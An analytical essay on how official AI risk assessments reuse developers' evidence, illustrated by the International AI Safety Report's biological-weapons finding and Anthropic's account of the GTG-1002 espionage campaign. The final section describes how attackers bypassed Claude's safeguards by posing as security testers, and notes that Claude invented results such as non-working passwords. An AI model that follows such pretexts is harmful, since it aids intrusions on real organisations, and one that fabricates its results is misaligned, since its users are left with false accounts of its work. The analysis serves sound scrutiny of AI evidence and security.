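# When governments assess AI risk with the developers' own evidence

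## How one source can look like several

Governments have begun to assess what the most capable AI models can do and how dangerous they may be. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. Some of it is public, in threat reports on misuse and in system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Officials receive some of it privately, in briefings or in comments on a draft. An official assessment is a judgement of AI capability or risk that a government or intergovernmental body makes, commissions or publishes. It can rest partly or almost entirely on the developers' evidence. Companies then sometimes cite the assessment as independent support for their original claims.

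In a hypothetical case, a company tests its new model and reports in the system card that the model could help an amateur break into a corporate network. Officials writing a government report on AI risk include the finding, using a phrase such as "recent evidence suggests". Six months later, the company writes in a policy paper that government experts share its concern. A journalist who reads all three documents counts three warnings, two from the company and one from the government, although only the company tested the model.

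Intelligence analysts use the term circular reporting when several reports seem to confirm one another but all repeat one original source. A well-known case began with forged papers about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger. Italian military intelligence passed them on, other agencies picked them up, and officials heard the same bad information through several channels and took it for corroboration. This error is called double counting, which means treating two reports that share a source as separate pieces of evidence. It can happen without forgery or bad faith. In the invented case, the company's finding may well be correct, but the journalist is still more confident than the evidence justifies. To catch the error, a reader needs the finding's provenance, which is the record of who first produced it, how they did so, and who passed it on.

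### What officials can do with a company's claim

Officials who receive a company's finding can simply relay it. They can also review it by reading the company's account of its methods, asking questions, and judging whether the conclusion follows. If they have the raw results, such as scores and transcripts, they can reanalyse them and calculate their own figures. They can also test the model themselves.

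The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments slightly differently and usefully identifies what each kind misses. It notes that a review of methodology cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when somebody runs the tests. A review of the whole safety argument relies on documents that describe how a safeguard is meant to work, which may not match how it works in practice. Replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's own tests, does find mistakes such as a biased scoring method or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. But outsiders who reuse the developer's questions and scoring rules will also reproduce any flaw in the questions. The forum therefore separates replication from assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods, although a statement that "the government tested the model" can refer to either.

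The forum's scheme doesn't include relaying a finding, which is reasonable because relaying a finding doesn't involve assessing it. In print, though, a relayed finding can look the same as one that has been tested.

### Five points of dependence

Even officials who do their own testing may need the developer's help or consent. An assessment can depend on the developer at five points.

1. Access to the model. Somebody must let the testers in, and decide which version they get and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as a matter of developers' discretion, often limited to "black-box" use, in which testers send inputs and read outputs. Evaluators rarely, if ever, see training data or the model's internal workings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the developer's permission as a separate requirement alongside access.

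2. Choice of threat model and thresholds. A threat model is an account of who could cause which harm with an AI system, and by what steps. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Officials who ask only whether a model has crossed the developer's threshold have accepted the developer's view of where danger begins.

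3. Design of the tests. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and not the ability to make a weapon, to take one of the Frontier Model Forum's own examples. Two institutions that use the same questions will make the same mistake.

4. Running of the tests. Whoever operates the model also controls the computing time, the tools and the elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

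5. The right to publish. Assessors may need the company's approval before they release a finding, or may have to leave parts out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a company, warns that excessive developer control over their access, notes or records could undermine the independence of the result, or at least its credibility.

Officials can occasionally assess AI risk without the company's cooperation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, covertly used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans, and published its account, *Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2026. But covert testers have only the access an ordinary customer has, so the method is of little use for a model the company has not released.

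An evaluator who controls one of these points does not necessarily control the others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and the public record contains no instance of Kenyan staff running a model. Throughout the study, evaluators who designed an evaluation but did not control the infrastructure it ran on were at most partly independent. The sample is small, the evidence comes from documents, and the infrastructure often belonged to funders or cloud providers rather than the developer under test. The distinction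 between designing a test and controlling how it is run still applies to a government that writes its own tests but has to run them on a company's terms.

A formal right to publish may also give researchers less freedom than it appears to. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even if nobody censors them.

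### What a second report is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how much an additional report should change anyone's mind. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task. The developer then reports that it can. Suppose also that the developer would issue this report 60% of the time if the model had the ability, and 10% of the time if it did not. Dividing the one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 6, which measures how strongly the report favours the claim. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

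posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Multiplied by 6, the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%.

Now a government report repeats the finding. If the government would have repeated it whether or not it was true, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and belief should stay at 40%. A reader who mistakes it for a second independent report multiplies the odds by 6 again, gets 36 to 9, and doubles their belief to 80% without any new evidence about the model.

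A real retest adds new evidence. Suppose that, given the developer's report, a positive result from the government's own test is three times as likely if the ability is real as if it is not. The ratio is lower than 6 because the testers may share some of the developer's assumptions. A positive result then raises the odds from 6:9 to 18:9, a probability of 67%. This is lower than the mistaken reader's 80%, but it is based on a second test.

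The retest could also have failed, whereas a repetition cannot lower belief in the claim and therefore cannot raise it either. Suppose the ratio of 3 comes from a test that is positive 90% of the time when the ability is real and 30% of the time when it is not. A negative result then has a ratio of 10 to 70, or one seventh, and reduces belief from 40% to about 9%, slightly below where it started.

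Officials who review a claim without testing it can still add some evidence, though less than a test would. If careful officials would include 90% of true claims in their report and only 75% of false ones, the inclusion of a claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises a reader's confidence in it from 40% to about 44%. The amount of evidence depends on how often the officials reject claims, which readers rarely know.

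Most real cases involve more than two reports, and the reports overlap without being copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what such a group is worth. Let *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, with errors of equal variance σ², and let every pair of errors have the correlation ρ. The average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *k* fully independent sources would have a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

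*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five uncorrelated sources count as five. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, they count as 5/3, or about 1.7 independent sources, and at ρ = 0.8 they count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.25 at ρ = 0.8.

Correlations this high are plausible. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected figures from several fields: 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. These are correlations between judgements, and judges also agree when they are all right, so their errors may be less correlated than the figures suggest. Nobody has a comparable number for AI assessments,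 but the five points of dependence indicate where shared errors would come from. For example, two bodies that use the developer's threat model will both overlook an attack that the developer did not think of.

Broomell and Budescu also describe a 1978 result of Hogarth's that is relevant to choosing a second assessor. Suppose the developer's estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. Averaging them with the estimates of an equally accurate assessor, which have a correlation of 0.9 with the developer's, raises the correlation with the truth only to 0.62. Averaging them instead with the estimates of a less accurate assessor, which have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth but only 0.3 with the developer's, raises it to 0.68. A government team with less skill than the company's can therefore improve the average more than a second expert team that works in the company's way.

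### Whether readers notice

This would matter little if people instinctively discounted repetition. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, with 240 people each, that tested whether they do. In the basic design, participants read invented news articles on whether Japan's economy would keep improving, then rated their agreement from 0 to 100. One group read four favourable articles that cited four different experts, and one unfavourable article. A second group read the same set, except that all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A baseline group read one favourable and one unfavourable article.

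Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points over the baseline, while citing one expert four times raised it by 13, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants could identify afterwards which sources they had read, so they had not overlooked the names.

The result held up in several further tests. Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students, who could not have checked anything, and put the same six facts about a Swedish tax plan into every favourable essay; the increases were 12 and 11 points. When participants had to identify the sources before giving a rating, the increases were 14 and 11 points, although signs of a partial discount appeared once the researchers excluded the most extreme ratings. They also asked people which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose agreement among different sources, a third saw no difference, and 16%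 preferred the single source. Even those who had just chosen different sources showed increases of 20 and 14 points, which did not differ significantly. However, that comparison involved only about 40 people per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference of six points.

The exception was a set of articles about a bear sighting at a local school, where several witnesses raised belief by 23 points and a single witness, quoted repeatedly, raised it by only 4. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know directly. Another explanation is that participants expected different economists to use the same data anyway, and so saw little difference between four economists and one. On either account, a claim about what an attacker could do with an AI model looks more like the claim about the Japanese economy than the one about the bear.

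Later work has qualified the finding. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* reports two experiments in which Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts about genetically modified crops. After the first few posts, one expert cited repeatedly was about as persuasive as several different experts. With more posts, people's confidence levelled off if they saw the single expert but kept rising if they saw several. So people do notice repetition, but they may need to see more than the three or four documents that a reader of AI policy is likely to see on one finding. Individuals also differ a good deal. The paper cites a study in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more credit to independent agreement. All these participants were members of the public or students, and officials may be better at tracing a source, or may just have less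 time to do it.

Explaining where a claim came from and how it was reached seems to help. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes an earlier study by Connor Desai's team in which the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions.

### When reuse does no harm

Officials cannot retest everything, and a rule against developer-supplied evidence would leave them ignorant of much that only developers know. Reusing a developer's claim is harmless if the official report names the source and says what officials did with the claim. For example, "The developer reports this result; we have not tested it" leaves readers' confidence at 40%, where it should be. Reuse is also harmless if the repetition adds no weight to the conclusion, as when a government laboratory takes a company's finding as a reason to test for something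 and then relies on its own result. Officials can check this by removing the company's finding from the report and seeing whether the conclusion still stands.

A third defence of reuse is that the claim runs against the company's interest. Common-law courts accept some second-hand testimony on this ground, since people seldom invent what damages them. Suppose the company would make the statement 2% of the time if it were false, instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio then rises from 6 to 30, and one report raises a prior of 10% to 77%. Only the original statement earns this extra weight. A ministry that repeats the admission is not speaking against its own interest, so its repetition still has a likelihood ratio of 1.

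Admissions of failure fit this description fairly well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed lapses in its safeguards, including about two weeks in which Claude Mythos Preview, among its most capable models, ran on an open access path without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. A company gains little by making that up. But Anthropic also said that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took the model's weights. Those statements favour the company, and the candid admission that came with them is no reason to accept them unchecked.

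Claims of danger are harder to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its 2025 models had been well below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer be certain of this for its current models. The statement has real disadvantages for Anthropic, since it invites regulation and commits the company to stricter safeguards, but it also advertises the models. WDBO, a Florida broadcaster, quoted a passage in which Anthropic describes today's models as "capable of assisting in a range of complex scientific research tasks", which would appeal to a pharmaceutical company. A warning can also impress investors and support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

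None of this makes the warning false, but it does make the warning weaker evidence than an admission of failure. If such benefits would lead a developer to issue a false warning 20% of the time, and it would still issue a true one 60% of the time, the ratio would be 3 and belief would rise from 10% to only 25%. Officials will hardly ever know these rates, but they can ask the company what it would have published had the test come out the other way, and whether it has ever published such a result.

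## The International AI Safety Report and its finding on biological weapons

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report* was created in response, and its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026. It says that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This finding is easy to trace because the report cites public sources for it.

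### Who wrote the report and who reviewed it

The British government commissioned the report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the report. It is therefore an official assessment, but ministers and civil servants did not control the text. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for it. The writing team has over 30 members, mostly from universities, think tanks and research institutes, and none lists a developer of leading AI models as an affiliation. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated the members of an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but did not endorse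 any policy.

The secretariat had nine people from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and five from Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio belongs to. The press release describes AISI's role as operational support.

Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, to a group of senior academics, and to about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the consultancy Deloitte and smaller firms. The writers considered all the comments and adopted them "where appropriate".

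Bengio and colleagues use "independence" narrowly, to mean that the writing team, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content. Neither a ministry nor OpenAI could strike out a sentence. This protects the writers' control of the text, but it does not make the evidence independent. The report synthesizes existing research, so the writers did not test any models for it. Where that research comes mainly from the companies, independent writers can judge it, qualify it or leave it out, but they cannot replace it.

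### Five documents from three companies

The finding about safeguards appears in at least six places in the report, including the executive summary and the opening list of developments since the previous edition. Four of the six have no citation. In the main text of the biology section, the report supports the finding with five documents, each written by a company about its own model: Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google's equivalent for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

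Bengio and colleagues disclose this by putting an asterisk beside every reference that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half its authors working at one. All five references have an asterisk. Few official documents on AI make it so easy to check where their evidence comes from, but people who read only the summary won't see the references or the asterisks.

Anthropic's decision concerned Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The company's safety policy ties levels of protection to capability thresholds, and requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to go without the extra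 protection, but had improved somewhat on relevant tasks. Anthropic then decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model even if it had not yet established a need, because it wanted to be ready in time and to get practice with the safeguards.

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that resemble dangerous ones. Some outside testers also reported that its behavior differed in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but it had not determined that the need existed. It was still evaluating the question and kept open the option of returning to the lower level. The sentence in the international report is correct, but it omits that Anthropic had chosen the safeguards before it had the test results.

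OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Under its framework, a model's biological capability is "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but that it would treat the model as High as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to cross it.

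The test results were mixed. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than OpenAI's earlier models, although all of them, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it was the best of the models tested but scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that examined the model for OpenAI, found it roughly level with the earlier model o3 except on tasks that required searching and combining many sources, where it did better. It answered four of ten very hard literature questions, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven experts whom OpenAI invited to try the model saw substantial benefits for people with laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and they found errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back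 by months.

Three weeks later, OpenAI classified GPT-5's reasoning model in the same way and in almost the same words.

The three companies' judgements are also not fully independent. SecureBio tested OpenAI's model and supplied the company with virology questions. SecureBio, Deloitte and other specialists advised Anthropic on which threats to consider, some of them at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum. Two SecureBio researchers then reviewed the international report informally. Biosecurity is a small field and none of this is improper, but the companies may share blind spots as a result. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the three companies would be equivalent to 1.5 independent sources under the formula for dependent sources.

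### What a precaution is evidence of

Adding safeguards can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely, because the harm would be very large. The decision to add them is therefore only weak evidence that the danger exists.

Suppose a cautious company would add safeguards 95% of the time if its model could help a novice, and 60% of the time if it could not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model could help should raise that to 15% when the company announces safeguards. If they mistake the decision for a positive test result, with the ratio of 6 used in the earlier example, they will raise it to 40%. If the company would have added safeguards whatever the tests showed, the ratio would be 1 and the announcement should not change anyone's mind about the model.

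Poor tests rarely rule anything out, so a company that uses them will more often have to announce that it could not exclude a danger. Such an announcement still carries some information. Anthropic had been able to place Claude 3.7 Sonnet below the threshold but could not do the same for its successor, and the difference between the two models' scores was real. That is evidence of a rising trend and a shrinking safety margin, but it does not show that the newer model had crossed the threshold.

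Some press coverage blurred the distinction between a precaution and a finding of risk. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), presented the precaution as a raised risk, although the article's first sentence used the words "might raise". The article explained that OpenAI had classified the model as High because it could potentially help a novice, but this is the definition of the threshold, not something OpenAI had found. Fortune (2025) kept the caveat, quoting OpenAI staff who said that they lacked definitive evidence. One of them thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also kept the distinction in *Risky Business*, praising OpenAI for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk".

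The International AI Safety Report is more careful with the developers' evidence in its biology section than in its opening list of developments. A box in the biology section quotes OpenAI's words "precautionary approach" and "definitive evidence", and explains that Anthropic's tests had not shown that its model reached the threshold. The report also warns that it remains uncertain how far such capabilities affect risk in practice. In the opening list, the sentence about safeguards is the only support for a statement, in bold type, that AI's scientific advances have "heightened concerns" about biological weapons. The statement is true, since the companies were concerned, but a minister could not learn from the list whether their concern was justified.

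### A laboratory trial with novices

The obvious way to test whether AI helps novices is to give it to some and not to others. Few such studies existed when Bengio and colleagues finished their review, which covers work published before December 2025. An Anthropic study, reported in the company's own system card, had found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. Bengio and colleagues also mentioned a study, part-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet out.

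This was very probably the trial that the research group Active Site published later in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous content switched off. Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3, was available from the first day. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials.

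The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), so there was no sign of an advantage. The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, at 69% against 55%. That gap fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. AI users also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

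The trial was too small to measure AI's effect reliably because success rates were much lower than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its main result is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one. The design also left out some tasks a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and joining the steps together, and some advantages one might have, such as more practice with AI. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it cannot settle questions about those of late 2026.

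Written tests produce very different results from laboratory studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, their average score rose from 5% to 28%. Bengio and colleagues had cited the same test, on which o3 outperformed 94% of the experts who took it. Answering a question about a failed experiment is evidently different from getting the experiment to work, so a threshold defined by what novices can do needs evidence from novices in laboratories.

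Active Site's trial is still not wholly independent of the developers. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders and had a seat on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the design and the practical work. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. More importantly, they took precautions that would have made it hard for a company to change a result it disliked. They registered the main outcome before the trial began, had an independent statistician assign the groups, and did not tell the people assessing the samples which group each came from. They did lower one success threshold after the trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI.

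The international report's "could not rule out" finding still stands after the trial, because an interval that reaches 2.62 does not rule out meaningful help either. But the trial does not support the stronger reading, that the companies had discovered models that enable novices. For the models of 2025, the best evidence from outside a company's own testing also leaves it uncertain whether they meaningfully help novices, as the companies had said.

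### Where the section's references come from

The table classifies the 81 distinct references in the report's biology section by who published or mostly wrote them. The company row contains the 18 references marked with an asterisk and two papers by Google DeepMind staff on the protein models AlphaFold and AlphaMissense. These two papers have no asterisk but seem to meet the report's rule for one. Documents from the Frontier Model Forum count as company-funded because its members are AI developers.

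| Origin | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 20 | 25% |
| Company-funded bodies | 2 | 2% |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 3 | 4% |
| Universities, think tanks, other non-profits and the press | 56 | 69% |

References seldom show who paid for a study, so the figure for company-funded work is a minimum.

By this count the section draws mostly on outside research, but those references cover many subjects, including protein design tools, the screening of DNA orders, vaccines and indoor air. On the narrower question of what the leading chatbots can do for a would-be attacker, companies supplied much more of the evidence. All five references for the finding about safeguards come from companies, as does the only study of people that found a substantial effect. A graph comparing models with experts on weapons-related tests also draws only on company documents. The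 main exceptions are the Virology Capabilities Test and a review by one of its authors.

None of the three government references reports a test of an AI model. They concern a British competition in microbial forensics, an American programme to detect bioterrorism and a World Health Organization resolution on laboratory safety. The lack of tests is surprising because the International AI Safety Report's secretariat is based in an institute that tests models. Timing may explain part of it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Hong and colleagues list among the few sources of hands-on laboratory evidence, came out in December 2025, just after the period the safety report covered.

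### How Anthropic used the report

Anthropic also cites the report to support its account of the danger. In its paper on its ASL-3 decision, it quotes the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), as saying that advances in AI are "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development", and states that addressing this risk is a key goal of its safety policy. Anthropic uses the quotation to establish that the threat is real in general, not as evidence about Claude Opus 4.

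The quotation is selective. The next sentence in the original describes models that write technical instructions better than experts with doctorates, but ends with the caveat that the practical utility of these instructions for novices "remains uncertain". The ASL-3 threshold specifically concerns novices. The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which followed in October, more bluntly described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested", noting that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication.

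The 2026 edition cites Anthropic's paper, which itself cites the 2025 edition for support. This circularity is fairly harmless, because Bengio and colleagues cite the paper as an example of developers' safeguards against harmful requests, and a company is a natural source for what safeguards it has installed. This would be circular reporting in the full sense if they had cited the paper as evidence of the danger. They come closer to that with the system card for the same model, which they cite for both the finding about safeguards and the claim that AI gives substantial help with proxy tasks. If Anthropic now cited the 2026 edition for either point, it would be indirectly citing its own system card.

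Third parties add up the sources in this way too. The introduction to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists warnings from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from OpenAI itself and from the International AI Safety Report. Even Hong and colleagues, in explaining why their trial matters, cite the 2026 report alongside documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to show that companies and governments regard biological risk as important. That use is fair because it only shows who is worried. Using the same list as evidence that the worry is correct would count the companies' evidence twice.

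### The case for letting companies review the text

Despite these problems, it is useful to have the companies review the draft because they can correct errors that nobody else would notice. OpenAI, for example, had published a score of 43% for o3 on the protocol questions, then lowered it in the ChatGPT Agent card after removing more of the cases in which the model could have found the answers online. An outside writer could easily have kept using the old number. Similarly, only OpenAI could have told SecureBio's testers what had happened when ChatGPT Agent apparently changed during their tests and began to give short answers after very little reasoning, which reduced its scores.

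Companies also know things they do not publish. Anthropic withheld details of the biological threats it had prioritised, to avoid giving anyone ideas, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes withhold entire test results for similar reasons. A reviewer from the company can at least warn the writers that a public result is out of date or misleading. Without such reviewers, the report would contain just as much evidence from developers, since system cards would still be the main source, but it would probably contain more mistakes in how that evidence is used.

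Companies may push for wording that suits them, and a list of reviewers' names does not show which sentences changed at whose request. The main defence is the writers' discretion over the text, and some of them were well placed to use it. Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, all members of the writing group, also co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which the biology section cites for the view that equipment, materials and complex procedures are still obstacles for novices. They could dispute a company's interpretation of its tests, but they did not have the means to rerun the tests.

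## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

Developers' threat reports on misuse are harder to check than system cards, because outsiders can in principle rerun a company's test of its model but cannot rerun an attack carried out through its service, and many of the records stay on the company's computers. The best-known threat report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, came out on 13 November 2025. In it, Anthropic described an operation that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

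The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Its operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. To get past Claude's training against harmful requests, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to intrusion.

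Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by giving passwords that did not work. That admission goes against Anthropic's interest. The 80 to 90% estimate does so only partly, because it embarrasses Anthropic by showing that its safeguards failed but also makes Claude look impressive.

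### What the percentage measures

Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, and did not publish the calculation. It has variously described the figure as a share of "tactical work" in the full report, of the whole campaign in a shorter post and, in testimony to Congress, of the work that previously required humans.

In one example from the full report, Claude works for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time is only about 3 or 4%. That figure leaves out the work of building the framework. According to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human labour. Including it would raise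 the human share, perhaps considerably.

Anthropic also had to correct its claim in the post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the original rate was hundreds of times too high. In the full report, Anthropic treats the operation's speed as proof that the model acted autonomously. Even the corrected rate is faster than a person could work, but ordinary scanning software is also faster than a person. The speed shows that the attackers had automated their work, but not how much of the automation needed an AI model. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), similarly wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

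### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could study the accounts, the instructions sent to Claude, Claude's output and the timing of each request. It acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, so it had little view of the attackers' other tools or discussions. Claude's output is also unreliable evidence of whether an intrusion worked, because Claude sometimes falsely claimed success. Anthropic said its investigation had validated the successful intrusions, but did not explain how. It had notified affected organisations, which could have checked their own systems, but it did not name them.

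Anthropic's attribution of the campaign to China rested partly on evidence from outside the logs. The early version of the full report presented the attribution as a fact, but a version quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* presented it as an assessment made "with high confidence", as the shorter post had. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. The Express Tribune reported that China denied involvement.

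Office hours are weak evidence, because other people share the time zone and an impostor could copy the schedule. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but readers cannot examine it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. She suggested they might have wanted Washington to notice.

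Different outsiders could check different parts of the account:

| Claim | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Some intrusions succeeded | The organisations attacked | Their own network records and traces to search for |
| A Chinese state group was responsible | Intelligence agencies and security firms | Details of the servers, accounts and methods |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Anyone to whom Anthropic opens its logs | The logs and a definition of the work |

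### The missing traces

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other organisations can search for in their own systems, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the digital fingerprints of their files. Anthropic's report had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that the attackers' techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable with existing tools. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted the report with an advisory on Chinese espionage from CISA and its foreign partners that included detailed indicators. Without such indicators, he noted, an organisation could not tell whether it had been a victim of the same campaign.

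The Stack collected harsher reactions. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn pointed out that Anthropic had not identified the attackers' tools or explained how a response team could spot an AI agent on its network. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released open models. Neither company's motive settles whether the attack happened as described.

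Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. CyberScoop did not report a reason, but several are plausible. Attackers can learn from published indicators which servers and accounts to abandon, and publication can also reveal how a company detects misuse or help people identify a victim. The indicators may also have been of limited use, because the group relied on common open-source tools and hid its traffic behind its own network.

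These reasons do not always rule out publication. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators in a report on another group that used language models and had suspected links to China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a section of indicators on a Russian espionage group, although that group used custom malware, which leaves more distinctive traces.

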